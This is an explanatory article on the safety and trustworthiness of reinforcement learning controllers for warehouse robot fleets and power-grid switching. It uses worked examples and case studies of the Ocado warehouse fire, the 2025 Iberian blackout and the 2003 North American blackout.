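# Trustworthy reinforcement learning for warehouse robots and power grid control

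## What learning agents do in warehouses and on power grids

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers are trying it in robotic warehouses and on high-voltage power grids. In a warehouse, the program helps direct a fleet of vehicles that fetch goods. On a grid, it reconnects lines and adjusts the output of power stations to keep lines from overloading. Both jobs require a new decision every few seconds or minutes, with far more options than anyone can compare in that time. A bad decision can injure someone in a warehouse or cut off a city's power. A learned controller is trustworthy to the extent that people have good reason to expect it to stay within safe limits, including in situations its training never covered.

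Grounds for trusting learning agents have become harder to find as the methods have improved. According to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning* (Nowé, 2024), older methods guaranteed that learning would settle on a policy but could handle only simple problems, while modern methods, which use neural networks, produce much richer behaviour but are much less transparent.

### How reinforcement learning works

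Suppose a robot has just collected a box and stands at a junction. A short aisle leads to the packing station in three moves, but the trip takes eight when another robot has stopped inside the aisle, out of view. The main corridor always takes five. The learned controller that chooses the route is the *agent*. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the robot's position and load, and each move open to the robot is an *action*. The agent receives a *reward* of 10 on delivery and nothing before that. Its *policy* is the rule that turns each state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. An *episode* is one complete run, here a single delivery.

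Earlier rewards usually count for more. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 10 × 0.9^5 = 5.90. The short aisle is worth 10 × 0.9^3 = 7.29 when it is clear and 10 × 0.9^8 = 4.30 when it is blocked. If the aisle is blocked on 30% of trips, it averages 6.39, so taking it is the better policy. The corridor is better only if the aisle is blocked on more than about 46% of trips.

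The agent does not know the 30% in advance. It tries both routes many times and estimates the value of each, moving the estimate slightly toward the latest result after every trip. If it moves a tenth of the way each time, a blocked trip lowers an estimate of 6.0 to 5.83. Many methods update the estimate after every step instead of waiting for the delivery, by comparing the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network supplies the estimates, the policy or both, and the method is called *deep* reinforcement learning.

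The formal model behind this is the *Markov decision process*, which van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, lay out in their survey of the grid work. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the earlier history adds nothing. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises the expected discounted return,

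V_π(s) = E_π[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ^2 r(s_2, a_2) + … | s_0 = s ].

E is the average over all possible random outcomes. That average includes only what a designer has written into r.

An agent has to take some bad actions to learn that they are bad, which is tolerable only in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason for Grid2Op, the open-source grid simulator used in most of the research. Grid2Op came out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid company RTE launched in 2019. It simulates the grid in five-minute steps, and an episode may last days, weeks or months. What an agent learns there holds for a real grid only as far as the simulator matches that grid.

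### Inside a robotic warehouse

A customer's order consists of *order-lines*, each naming an item and a quantity, and *order-picking* means fetching those items. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two arrangements. In *person-to-goods* picking, people walk the aisles and take items off the shelves, and robots may carry them. In *goods-to-person* picking, machines bring the shelves or containers to a person at a fixed station. The second arrangement handles more goods but is expensive to build and harder to adjust when demand changes, so mainly large operators use it. The usual measure of success in both is the *pick rate*, the number of order-lines completed per hour, which makes it an obvious reward for a learning agent.

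Amazon is the best-known case of goods-to-person picking. Low vehicles drive under a shelf unit, lift it and carry it to a workstation; the Hercules model can carry about 567 kilograms. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a site in Kent, Washington, that can handle more than a million items a day this way. The company had over a million robots by October 2026, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), but most of them only move things, and the arms that can grasp a product or parcel number in the thousands. One such arm, Vulcan, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) in early 2025. For about 19% of requests, the arm's planning failed before it could make an attempt, and people took over. People will share these buildings with robots for some time, and each handover can send a shelf on an extra trip through the traffic.

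Running the fleet requires deciding which robot fetches which item (*task assignment*) and how each robot gets there without two robots occupying the same spot or meeting head-on (*path finding*). Most systems make these decisions separately to save computation (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026, *CARVS*), but the assignment can then send a robot straight into a jam. In *lifelong* path finding, each robot receives a new goal as soon as it reaches the old one, so a plan that looks good now can cause congestion later.

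A learning agent may take over only a small part of this work. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that sets only the order of priority among robots. A conventional planner then works out the routes one by one, steering each robot around those with higher priority. In simulation, this moved on average 25% more goods than random priority orders did. The Dematic order-picking study by Krnjaic and colleagues uses learning to assign tasks and an ordinary shortest-path program to direct movement. Because a "learned warehouse controller" may not steer the robots at all, any judgement of its safety has to start from what it decides.

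### Inside a grid control room

A transmission grid carries electricity at 100,000 volts or more from power stations to the local networks that serve homes and businesses. Control-room operators work around the clock to keep flows within the limits of the equipment, voltage within its range, and generation equal to consumption. Learning agents mostly work on the flows. In the competitions, as van der Sar and colleagues note, the simulator controls voltage and balance automatically, which leaves out a good part of the operators' job.

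Power spreads over all the available lines according to their electrical resistance, so nobody can send it from a chosen power station to a chosen town. The heat in a line rises with the square of the current, so 10% more current means 21% more heat, and a hot line expands and sags. If it sags too close to the ground, current can jump across the gap, which Kelly and colleagues give as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Engineers express the danger as *line loading* (ρ), the flow on a line divided by its limit. A line with ρ above 1 is overloaded. It can withstand this briefly, but equipment or operators will disconnect it if the overload lasts.

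Disconnecting an overloaded line protects it but shifts its power onto other lines. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, together carry 240. Each carries 80, so ρ = 0.8 and all three are within their limits. If lightning takes out one line, the other two carry 120 each and ρ rises to 1.2. If one of those then disconnects, the last line must carry 240, or 2.4 times its limit. This is a cascading failure, and it can end in a blackout. The *N-1 rule* is meant to prevent this by requiring the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Under that rule, the three lines may carry at most 200 megawatts in total, which keeps ρ at or below 0.67 when all three are in service.

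Operators can relieve overloaded lines in several ways. The cheapest are *topology actions*, which cost almost nothing because they only operate switches. One kind switches a whole line in or out. The other works inside a substation, where lines, generators and loads (groups of consumers) attach to metal bars called busbars. With everything on one busbar, the substation acts as a single junction. Moving some of the elements to a second busbar splits it into two junctions, which changes the routes the power takes. *RL2Grid*, a benchmark for grid agents (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), mentions a debate over how often engineers can operate the same switch without wearing it out. Operators can also change the planned output of generators, which is called *redispatch*, but the grid company has to pay for it. Cutting off consumers is the last resort.

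### Why researchers turn to learning

Cheap as they are, topology actions are hard to choose among. Marchesini and colleagues give a formula for the number of ways to arrange a substation with two busbars:

2^(lines + generators + loads − 1) − 2^(generators + loads) − 1.

For a substation with two generators, one load and four lines, the formula gives 2^6 − 2^3 − 1 = 55 arrangements. The first term counts every way of placing the seven elements on two busbars, halved because swapping the busbars changes nothing. The second term equals the number of arrangements with all four lines on the same busbar, most of which would leave a generator or load on the other busbar without a line. The formula then subtracts one more. The count roughly doubles with each added element. A substation with seventeen elements, most of them lines, has over 65,000 arrangements, and the benchmark's larger grids include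 substations of that size.

The number of choices also multiplies with each step planned ahead. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) uses a small grid of 14 substations with 219 available actions at each step, which gives about 10.5 million possible sequences of three actions. A planner also cannot treat the steps separately, because an action taken now affects which actions will be available later (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*, 2023).

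In a warehouse, the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can stay put or move in four directions, ten robots have 5^10 joint actions, nearly ten million, and a hundred robots have about 8 × 10^69. Finding paths for many robots and choosing a grid's topology are both NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Control-room operators rely on experience instead and leave much of the grid's flexibility unused. Reinforcement learning is attractive because it does most of the computing during training, so the finished policy can choose actions quickly.

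Results so far only partly support this hope. According to Zheng and colleagues, learning has not generally replaced strong conventional planners in lifelong path finding. On power grids, *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes how poorly a naive agent explores such a large set of actions, and most teams shrink the set before learning starts. One successful competition team cut it from roughly 65,000 actions to 208. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the runner-up in the 2022 competition used brute-force search after failing to do better with reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) likewise concluded that reinforcement learning alone is not enough and needs some rules from grid engineering. The systems worth assessing are therefore mostly hybrids, with a learned part inside conventional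 software.

### What makes these agents hard to trust

Learning agents in warehouses and on power grids face three common difficulties: they observe only part of their environment, they do not act alone, and good average performance does not guarantee good performance in every case.

A learning agent may have to act on incomplete information about its surroundings, a problem researchers call *partial observability*. A warehouse robot at a junction may be unable to see into the aisle, and most warehouses do not track where their workers are. In the model that Li and colleagues use, the planner learns only whether a person is currently serving a robot, and cannot know when that will end. Grid operators can observe far more, but they cannot foresee a lightning strike an hour ahead. Designers sometimes limit what an agent observes on purpose. Zetto and colleagues recommend showing it only the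 line loads, which may well help it learn, but the agent cannot take account of anything left out when it makes decisions.

Learning agents act alongside other machines and people. A robot waiting in a narrow aisle for a worker to load it blocks everyone behind it. When Li and colleagues added such waits to their simulations, some conventional planners completed less than a tenth of the tasks they completed at their best. The same model counts only collisions between robots and does not treat people as obstacles, so a plan that is "collision-free" in this sense may still be unsafe for staff. A grid agent shares its network with neighbouring control centres, the companies that own the generators, and protection equipment that disconnects lines within milliseconds, far less time than a five-minute step.

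An agent that maximizes average reward may still risk a rare disaster, even when the reward includes a penalty for it. Suppose the robot has a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting someone on each trip down the short aisle, and the designer sets a penalty of 1,000 for a collision. That lowers the aisle's average value by at most 0.1. The aisle was ahead by 0.49 before the penalty, so the agent still takes it.

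Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural-network agent on their 14-substation grid and copied its behaviour into a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests that an engineer can read. Over 100 simulated episodes of up to three weeks each, the tree earned a mean reward of 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the network and 1,821 for doing nothing. The tree was the best controller in the study, but 41 of its 100 episodes still ended in failure. In one episode that it completed, it briefly pushed a line above ρ = 1.2. The test was also easier than real operation, because Grid2Op's basic rules do not require N-1 security. An agent can therefore complete an episode with a high score even when a single fault could have overloaded the grid.

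## Setting the limits: hazards, safe states and what the agent may control

Before anyone trains an agent, the engineers responsible for a warehouse or grid have to decide whether they need one, work out what harm it could do, and choose which decisions to leave to it.

### Whether to use learning at all

On a grid, the main alternative to learning is an optimisation solver. An engineer writes down a cost to minimise and a list of limits, and the solver searches for the cheapest plan that meets all of them. For line switching, each line gets a variable z, which is 1 if the line is in service and 0 if it is open, and the flow F on the line must satisfy

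F_min · z ≤ F ≤ F_max · z,

where F_min and F_max are the line's limits in the two directions. An open line therefore carries nothing, and a line in service stays within its limits. The solver either returns a plan that meets every limit in the model or reports that it has found none. A neural network always returns an answer, whether or not the answer respects the limits.

*Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching* (Abiala, Sang and Gerdes, 2026) compared a reinforcement learning agent with an optimization solver on a test grid with 24 junctions and 38 lines. Each could open up to five lines to reduce the cost of generation, which allows nearly 585,000 combinations. The agent took about 1.4 milliseconds per decision, while the solver took between 357 and 726 milliseconds, depending on how many lines it could open. With two lines, the agent achieved 97%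 of the solver's savings, but with five it achieved only 77%. It had learned which lines are often worth opening and mostly missed those that help only at particular levels of demand.

The agent was up to 547 times faster than the solver, but a controller that decides every five minutes loses nothing by waiting 0.7 seconds. Speed matters more on large grids, because the solver's time grows exponentially with the number of lines. However, the agent learned partly by imitating the solver's solutions, and computing those took most of the 73 minutes of preparation. On a grid too large for the solver, such examples would be hard to obtain. Training also enforced the limits only through penalties, so the agent could still violate them. The model left out the N-1 rule and voltage limits, so neither method had to respect them.

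Warehouses already have fast search-based planners, which look for collision-free routes for all the robots. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) adapted one of these planners, LaCAM, to vehicles with a heading and a speed. The adapted version regularly planned routes for several hundred vehicles within a few seconds. In the simulations in *Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse* (2025), which tested up to 512 robots, most learned planners kept up with a later version of LaCAM only up to 128 robots.

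The layout can reverse the ranking, though. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) gave each method one minute to find paths. On one layout, a classical search succeeded every time and two learned planners succeeded in 96% and 90% of cases. On another, the same search succeeded in 44% of cases, a more elaborate search in 80%, and the learned planners in 94% and 98%. A company would have to run this comparison on its own floor plan.

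A reasonable default is to keep the conventional method wherever it produces a plan in time, and to use learning for decisions where a poor choice wastes money or time but does not endanger anyone. The priority-setting agent of Zheng and colleagues fits this description. A bad order slows deliveries, but the conventional planner is still used to keep the routes apart. Because that planner handles robots one by one, it can fail to find routes for all of them even when such routes exist, so the system needs a repair step for those cases.

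### Turning hazards into constraints

A *constraint* is a limit that the agent must respect whatever the reward. To find the constraints, engineers can start from the losses they want to prevent and work backwards. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) does this in a proposed design for a robot that carries goods among people at up to 2 metres per second. Negri, who heads a robot safety centre at Amazon Robotics, starts from three losses: an injured worker, damaged equipment and lost operating time. Each hazard that could lead to one of these losses gets a matching constraint. For example, because moving fast near people is dangerous, the robot is limited to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. Negri then examines how each of the robot's commands could cause harm by being absent, late, premature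 or too long.

Constraints differ in how strictly they must hold. Let g be the amount by which the system exceeds a limit, so g ≤ 0 means it is within the limit.

- *At every moment:* g ≤ 0 at every time t.
- *On average:* E[c] ≤ d, where c is some cost, such as minutes of delay, and d is the amount allowed.
- *With a stated probability:* P(g ≤ 0 at every time up to T) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk over the period T.

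An average can hide a brief but serious overload. A line that runs at ρ = 0.8 for nine hours and at 1.3 for one hour averages 0.85, yet the hour at 1.3 could be long enough for protection equipment to disconnect it. Averages suit quantities that build up gradually, such as wear on switches. A limit expressed as a probability needs a stated period. If a limit holds with 99.9% probability in any one hour, and the hours are independent, the probability that it holds throughout 1,000 hours is only 37%. A fleet of 1,000 robots accumulates 1,000 robot-hours in a single hour.

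The table lists three hazards for each sector. The first two warehouse constraints come from Negri's analysis, while the blocked-aisle limit and the 99% figure are illustrative.

| Sector | Hazard | Constraint | When it must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | A robot reaches a person before it can stop | Distance to any person exceeds the braking distance | At every moment |
| Warehouse | The stop command comes too late | Command follows detection of a person within 100 milliseconds | In 95% of cases, and within 150 milliseconds in all |
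| Warehouse | Stationary robots block the aisles | Delay per robot stays below a set number of minutes a day | On average |
| Grid | The loss of one line overloads others | ρ stays at or below 1 after the loss of any single component | At every moment |
| Grid | High voltage makes generators disconnect | Voltage stays below the setting at which each generator's protection acts | At every moment |
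| Grid | Wind or solar output differs from the forecast | ρ stays at or below 1 | With 99% probability over a day |

A safety constraint that must always hold may depend on a system that sometimes fails. Negri requires the robot to keep its braking distance from people "at all times", but the target for its perception system is to detect at least 98% of hazards over 50,000 test scenarios, which allows up to 1,000 misses. The timing requirement is firmer because it sets a maximum of 150 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in that time, and engineers can add this to the braking distance.

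Constraints can also conflict. The same analysis requires that the robot always be able to move in normal operation, but it cannot move safely when people are standing close on every side. Someone has to decide in advance which constraint takes priority, and here preventing injury is clearly more important than avoiding delay.

No method guarantees a complete list of hazards. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 incident in which a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent during normal work. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but its safety system took no account of what the robot was carrying.

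### Choosing what the agent controls

In a warehouse, an agent may assign tasks, set priorities or steer the robots. On a grid, it may advise an operator, operate switches itself or regulate voltage. The more directly it controls the equipment, the less time anyone has to catch a mistake. An operator can take minutes to reject a proposed switching action, but the fastest voltage controls act within a fraction of a second.

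The agent should have no power over the *safety functions*, the parts of a machine or grid that are there to prevent harm. In a warehouse, the most important is the protective stop, which halts a robot when a sensor detects something too close. On a grid, relays disconnect equipment when current or voltage passes a set threshold. EHS Today argues that a robot's stop must follow fixed, verifiable rules and must work even when the navigation software has misread its surroundings. The reliability ratings used in safety standards depend on this independence from the navigation software. The argument is persuasive for a 3,000-pound (about 1,360-kilogram) vehicle, since nobody can list in advance every way a neural network might misjudge a scene.

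Real designs may be less cleanly divided. In the robot that Negri analyses, the stop command can fail to follow if the learned perception system misses part of the robot's surroundings, although the robot also has a simple proximity check. A buyer would need to ask which sensors and software the stop depends on.

An agent with no access to the stop can still make it less effective. In one of Negri's scenarios, 50 robots work in a system designed for 20, which raises the processing delay from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, each robot then travels about 32 centimetres further before it reacts, even though no component has failed. An agent that only assigns tasks could create this situation by sending too many robots to the same zone, so its constraints should include a maximum number of robots per zone.

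### When stopping is safe

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without danger. For most warehouse robots this means standing still, and a wheeled robot that loses battery power stops by itself. The *fallback action*, which the system takes when the agent fails or other software blocks its proposal, can therefore be to stop.

Stopping is not always safe. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, and such machines can weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kilograms), according to EHS Today. A robot that halts in front of an emergency exit blocks it, and an arm that halts halfway through a lift leaves its load hanging. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers approve an exit state for interrupted actions and then test it by withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random points. An arm interrupted in mid-lift, for example, might lower the container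 before stopping.

Stopping the robots cannot remove every hazard, as a fire at a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado in Erith, south-east London, shows. Ocado's robots travel on top of a large storage grid and lift boxes of groceries out of it. On 16 July 2021, three of them collided and a fire started; no learned controller was involved. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 800 staff left before the crews arrived, and that around 100 firefighters had the fire under control more than thirteen and a half hours after the brigade was called. Nobody was hurt. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) puts the damage at less than 1% of the storage grid and credits the sprinklers and other fire measures, many of which followed a safety review in 2019. Another Ocado warehouse, at Andover, burned down that year after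 an electrical fault, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*. Erith was operating again two days after the collision, though Ocado had to cancel thousands of orders.

Ocado gave no reason for the collision in its statement, so it is hard to say whether an agent could have prevented it. Better task assignment might have reduced traffic, but it would not have helped if a robot had lost track of its position or failed to brake, because a collision-free plan protects only robots that follow it. After the impact, an agent could have sent the other robots elsewhere, but it took sprinklers and firefighters to put out the fire. The hazard list for such a site has to include both collisions and what a damaged robot may do afterward.

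A power grid can't stop and wait as a robot can, because electricity keeps flowing whether or not the controller acts. An agent that leaves every switch alone during an overload may allow a cascade of failures to begin. Its fallback must be something that can keep running the grid, such as a conventional controller or an operator with a prepared plan, and it must be ready before the time to act runs out.

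### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the official investigation by 49 experts from grid companies and regulators. The panel found several interacting causes and described the blackout as the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage. Again, no learned controller was involved.

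Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Long lines carrying little power also supply it. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars.

The trouble began when power, voltage and frequency oscillated from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators cut exports to France, connected more lines in southern Spain and changed how the direct-current link to France worked. These measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, according to Modern Power Systems' account of the panel's earlier factual report.

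Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates the effect just after 12:32, when the output of large plants fell by about 500 megawatts. At a power factor of 0.98, the ratio of reactive power to output is tan(arccos 0.98), or about 0.2, so the plants suddenly absorbed about 100 megavars less. The remaining events of the blackout took less than a minute.

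| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Protection disconnects a transformer near Granada, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems start cutting off consumers |
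| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the others. The Granada group alone had been absorbing 165 megavars. The relays protected equipment as intended, but this also spread the failure. An agent should not control relays, but its constraints must account for their settings.

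The voltage limits on the main network would have given little warning of the cascade. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400-kilovolt network was at 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435. The relay had responded to the voltage on the other side of the transformer. An agent required to keep the network below 435 kilovolts would still have been meeting that requirement as the cascade started.

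An agent of the kind researchers train in Grid2Op, which changes the topology every five minutes, would most likely have had no decision to make in the 27 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the collapse. Earlier, it might have made matters worse. Lightly loaded lines were helping to push the voltage up, and an agent rewarded for low ρ would have scored well in those conditions.

An agent controlling shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, would have been more useful. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage, and Power Magazine reports that they had no time to reconnect them by hand. Automatic switching might have removed that delay. The Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica (2025), says that reactors cannot make up for generators that fail to adjust to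 the voltage. The company has an interest in blaming the generators, but Albustami and Taha found something similar in simulation. In the worst cascades on two test grids, even fast-switching reactors could not prevent the disconnections by themselves, whereas adjusting the reactive power of the renewable plants could.

An agent in Spain could not have used that remedy. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that Spain had long required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability. The grid company planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

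Some disturbances are too fast for any controller. Albustami and Taha studied 60 simulated events that pushed the voltage at a plant to its relay setting, and found a fast response that would prevent further disconnections in 34 of them. In one of the remaining cases, the voltage passed the setting within 5 milliseconds, but the fastest device needed 20 milliseconds to begin responding.

Acting in the minutes before 12:32 could have achieved more. The same study checked 74 possible disturbances on a simulated grid of 2,000 junctions that reproduces the Iberian mechanism. Its method, which solves physics equations and involves no learning, took under four minutes and flagged the fall in renewable output as dangerous before it happened. It also flagged 45 of the other 73 disturbances. An operator or agent with that list could not have guarded against each one separately and would have needed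 to make the whole grid less fragile. In the simulation, switching the plants to voltage control achieved this, and no plants disconnected.

The emergency fallback also failed. Automatic systems in both countries began disconnecting consumers at 12:33:19, the standard response to a shortage of generation. But consumers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it can raise the voltage further. In the simulated grid, one plant was already close to its relay setting, and 18 of the 32 tests that disconnected consumers raised a plant's voltage to the level at which its relay starts to act.

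## Acting on incomplete and faulty information

A constraint protects people only if the controller can detect whether the system is violating it. A robot cannot keep its distance from a worker it has not detected, and an agent cannot relieve an overload that no meter reports. Designers therefore need a way to represent what the agent does not know, and rules for acting under that uncertainty.

### States, observations and beliefs

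A Markov decision process assumes that the agent sees the current state. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) drops this assumption, so the agent sees only an observation z and not the true state s. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) defines a POMDP by adding to the Markov decision process a set of observations and a function O(z | s), which gives the probability of observing z when the true state is s.

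Since one observation can fit several states, the agent also has to use what it saw and did earlier. A *belief* b condenses that history into a probability for each possible true state. After action a and observation z, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N,

where N is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum predicts how the situation has changed since the last observation. Multiplying by O then favours the states that best explain what the agent has just observed.

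Suppose a person is behind a rack in 2% of aisle crossings, and the robot's sensor misses 10% of these people but never raises a false alarm. If the sensor reports nothing, the probability that someone is there is

(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.002 / 0.982 ≈ 0.20%.

The reading has cut the risk to a tenth of what it was, which is good for one crossing. But a fleet that makes 10,000 crossings a day will still make 20 of them with an undetected person in the aisle.

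The robot could wait a second and look again. If there is a 0.5% chance that someone steps into an empty aisle during that second, the predicted probability that someone is in the aisle rises to 0.70%, and a second reading that detects no one lowers it to 0.07%. This calculation assumes that the two misses are independent. If a rack blocked the sensor's view the first time, a second look from the same spot will miss the same person.

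### What stays hidden

A warehouse fleet controller can have faulty information about its robots as well as incomplete information about people behind racks. It works from positions that the robots report over a wireless network. If a report is half a second old, a robot moving at 2 metres per second is a metre from its reported position. If two robots are approaching each other at that speed and both reports are half a second old, they are two metres closer than their reported positions indicate. When a message fails to arrive, the controller cannot determine whether the robot has stopped or has only lost contact.

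Hidden information matters less when the agent's decision cannot hurt anyone. Zheng and colleagues' agent makes such a decision when it chooses priority orders, a task they treat as a POMDP.

Terminals in a power grid's substations send switch positions, voltages and power flows to the control centre. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the interval between readings as a few seconds to several minutes. Some equipment has no meter. Information about neighbouring grids can be even older. In 2003, some companies updated the shared record of lines out of service only once a day.

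A wrong switch status can do more damage than a wrong flow reading because it corrupts the model of how the grid is connected, on which every other calculation depends. This is a particular concern for topology agents, because a switching action chosen from the wrong substation arrangement may send power along unintended paths.

### How grid companies fill the gaps

Control centres already have a tool for incomplete data, called *state estimation*. It combines the available measurements with a model of the network to estimate the voltage at every junction and the flow on every line, including those without meters. The usual method looks for the grid state x that minimises

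J(x) = Σ_i (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i²,

where z_i is a meter's reading, h_i(x) is the reading that the model predicts for state x, and σ_i is the meter's typical error. Accurate meters therefore count for more. The result is a single best estimate, whereas a belief gives a probability for each possible state.

In a substation with three lines and no generators or consumers, the power flowing in must equal the power flowing out. If one meter shows 100 megawatts coming in and another shows 60 going out, the third line must be carrying 40 out, even if it has no meter. If it has a meter that shows 46, the readings disagree by 6. When the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate adjusts each reading by 2, giving 102 in, and 58 and 44 out. Without the third meter, an error in either of the other two would go unnoticed and make the estimate for the third line wrong by the same amount.

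Suppose the model wrongly records the third line as open and carrying no power. The other two flows must then be equal. The best fit to readings of 100 and 60 megawatts is 80 for both, so each meter appears to be wrong by 20 megawatts. The estimator may return this poor fit with a warning, or it may fail to find a solution.

Operators rely on the state estimate to check that the grid meets the N-1 rule. *Contingency analysis* software starts from the estimate and simulates losing each component in turn to see what would overload. When state estimation fails, the control room usually loses this check too.

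### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The estimator and the alarms both failed in the hours before the 2003 blackout, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The blackout, which involved no learned controller, began on the Ohio network of FirstEnergy, a grid company serving Cleveland and Akron. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for monitoring the reliability of that network and others in the region.

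| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | A line in southern Ohio touches a tree and disconnects | MISO's model still shows it in service |
| 14:14 | No major change | FirstEnergy's alarms stop working, without any warning |
| 14:27 | A line that FirstEnergy shares with a neighbour disconnects and reconnects | FirstEnergy receives no alarm and dismisses the neighbour's call |
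| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses a main line carrying 44% of its rated limit | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
| 15:32 | A second main line disconnects at 88% of its limit | MISO detects an overload elsewhere and calls FirstEnergy at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | The shared line disconnects for good, at 93% of its emergency limit | A minute later, a FirstEnergy operator reports that the computers are not updating |
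| 16:06 | Another main line disconnects and the wider cascade begins | MISO's estimator has been fully back in service for two minutes |

At about 12:15, MISO's estimator returned a solution with too large an error because its model had the wrong status for a line. An analyst corrected the status and obtained a good solution by 13:00. To find the fault, the analyst had switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, and then went to lunch without switching it back on. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then a line in southern Ohio had disconnected, so the estimator failed again. At 15:09 an engineer identified that line as the likely cause, but an operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. Twenty minutes later, they telephoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that it was disconnected.

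At FirstEnergy, the alarm software stalled while processing an event, and the system was not set up to report that the alarms had failed. The main server broke down at 14:41. The control system then moved the stalled software to a backup server, which broke down 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw every program running, but did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

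The first two lines failed well within their limits, and the third was still below its emergency limit. Kelly and colleagues attribute the blackout to sagging lines, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. An agent that watched only line loading would have had no reason to expect a line to fail at ρ = 0.44. The agent could still have helped after that failure, since the grid no longer met the N-1 rule and the cascade was still an hour away. According to the task force's modelling, cutting off some consumers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the last critical line in service. FirstEnergy did not try this because it did not know it had lost any lines.

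FirstEnergy's operators treated the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong, which is reasonable only while the alarms work. Outside reports should have changed their minds quickly. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the alarms are working, and that a report of trouble with no matching alarm is 50 times as likely if they have failed. One such report reduces the odds to 20 to 1. A second, independent report makes it 2.5 to 1 that the alarms have failed. The neighbouring company's first two calls concerned the same event, so they count for little more than one report. But by shortly after 15:35, two power plants and another control centre had also called. The operators rarely shared such information with one another, so each had only part of the evidence.

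An agent could have made the same mistake. After the servers failed, the pens on FirstEnergy's paper charts kept drawing the last valid value as a flat line. A neural network receives the same input from a frozen measurement as from a steady one. To address this, designers can timestamp every measurement, give the agent the age of each reading, and switch to the fallback when readings get too old. A regular test alarm would similarly reveal a stalled alarm system. Much of FirstEnergy's data was still good, and its system kept sending accurate measurements to MISO and the neighbouring company throughout the afternoon.

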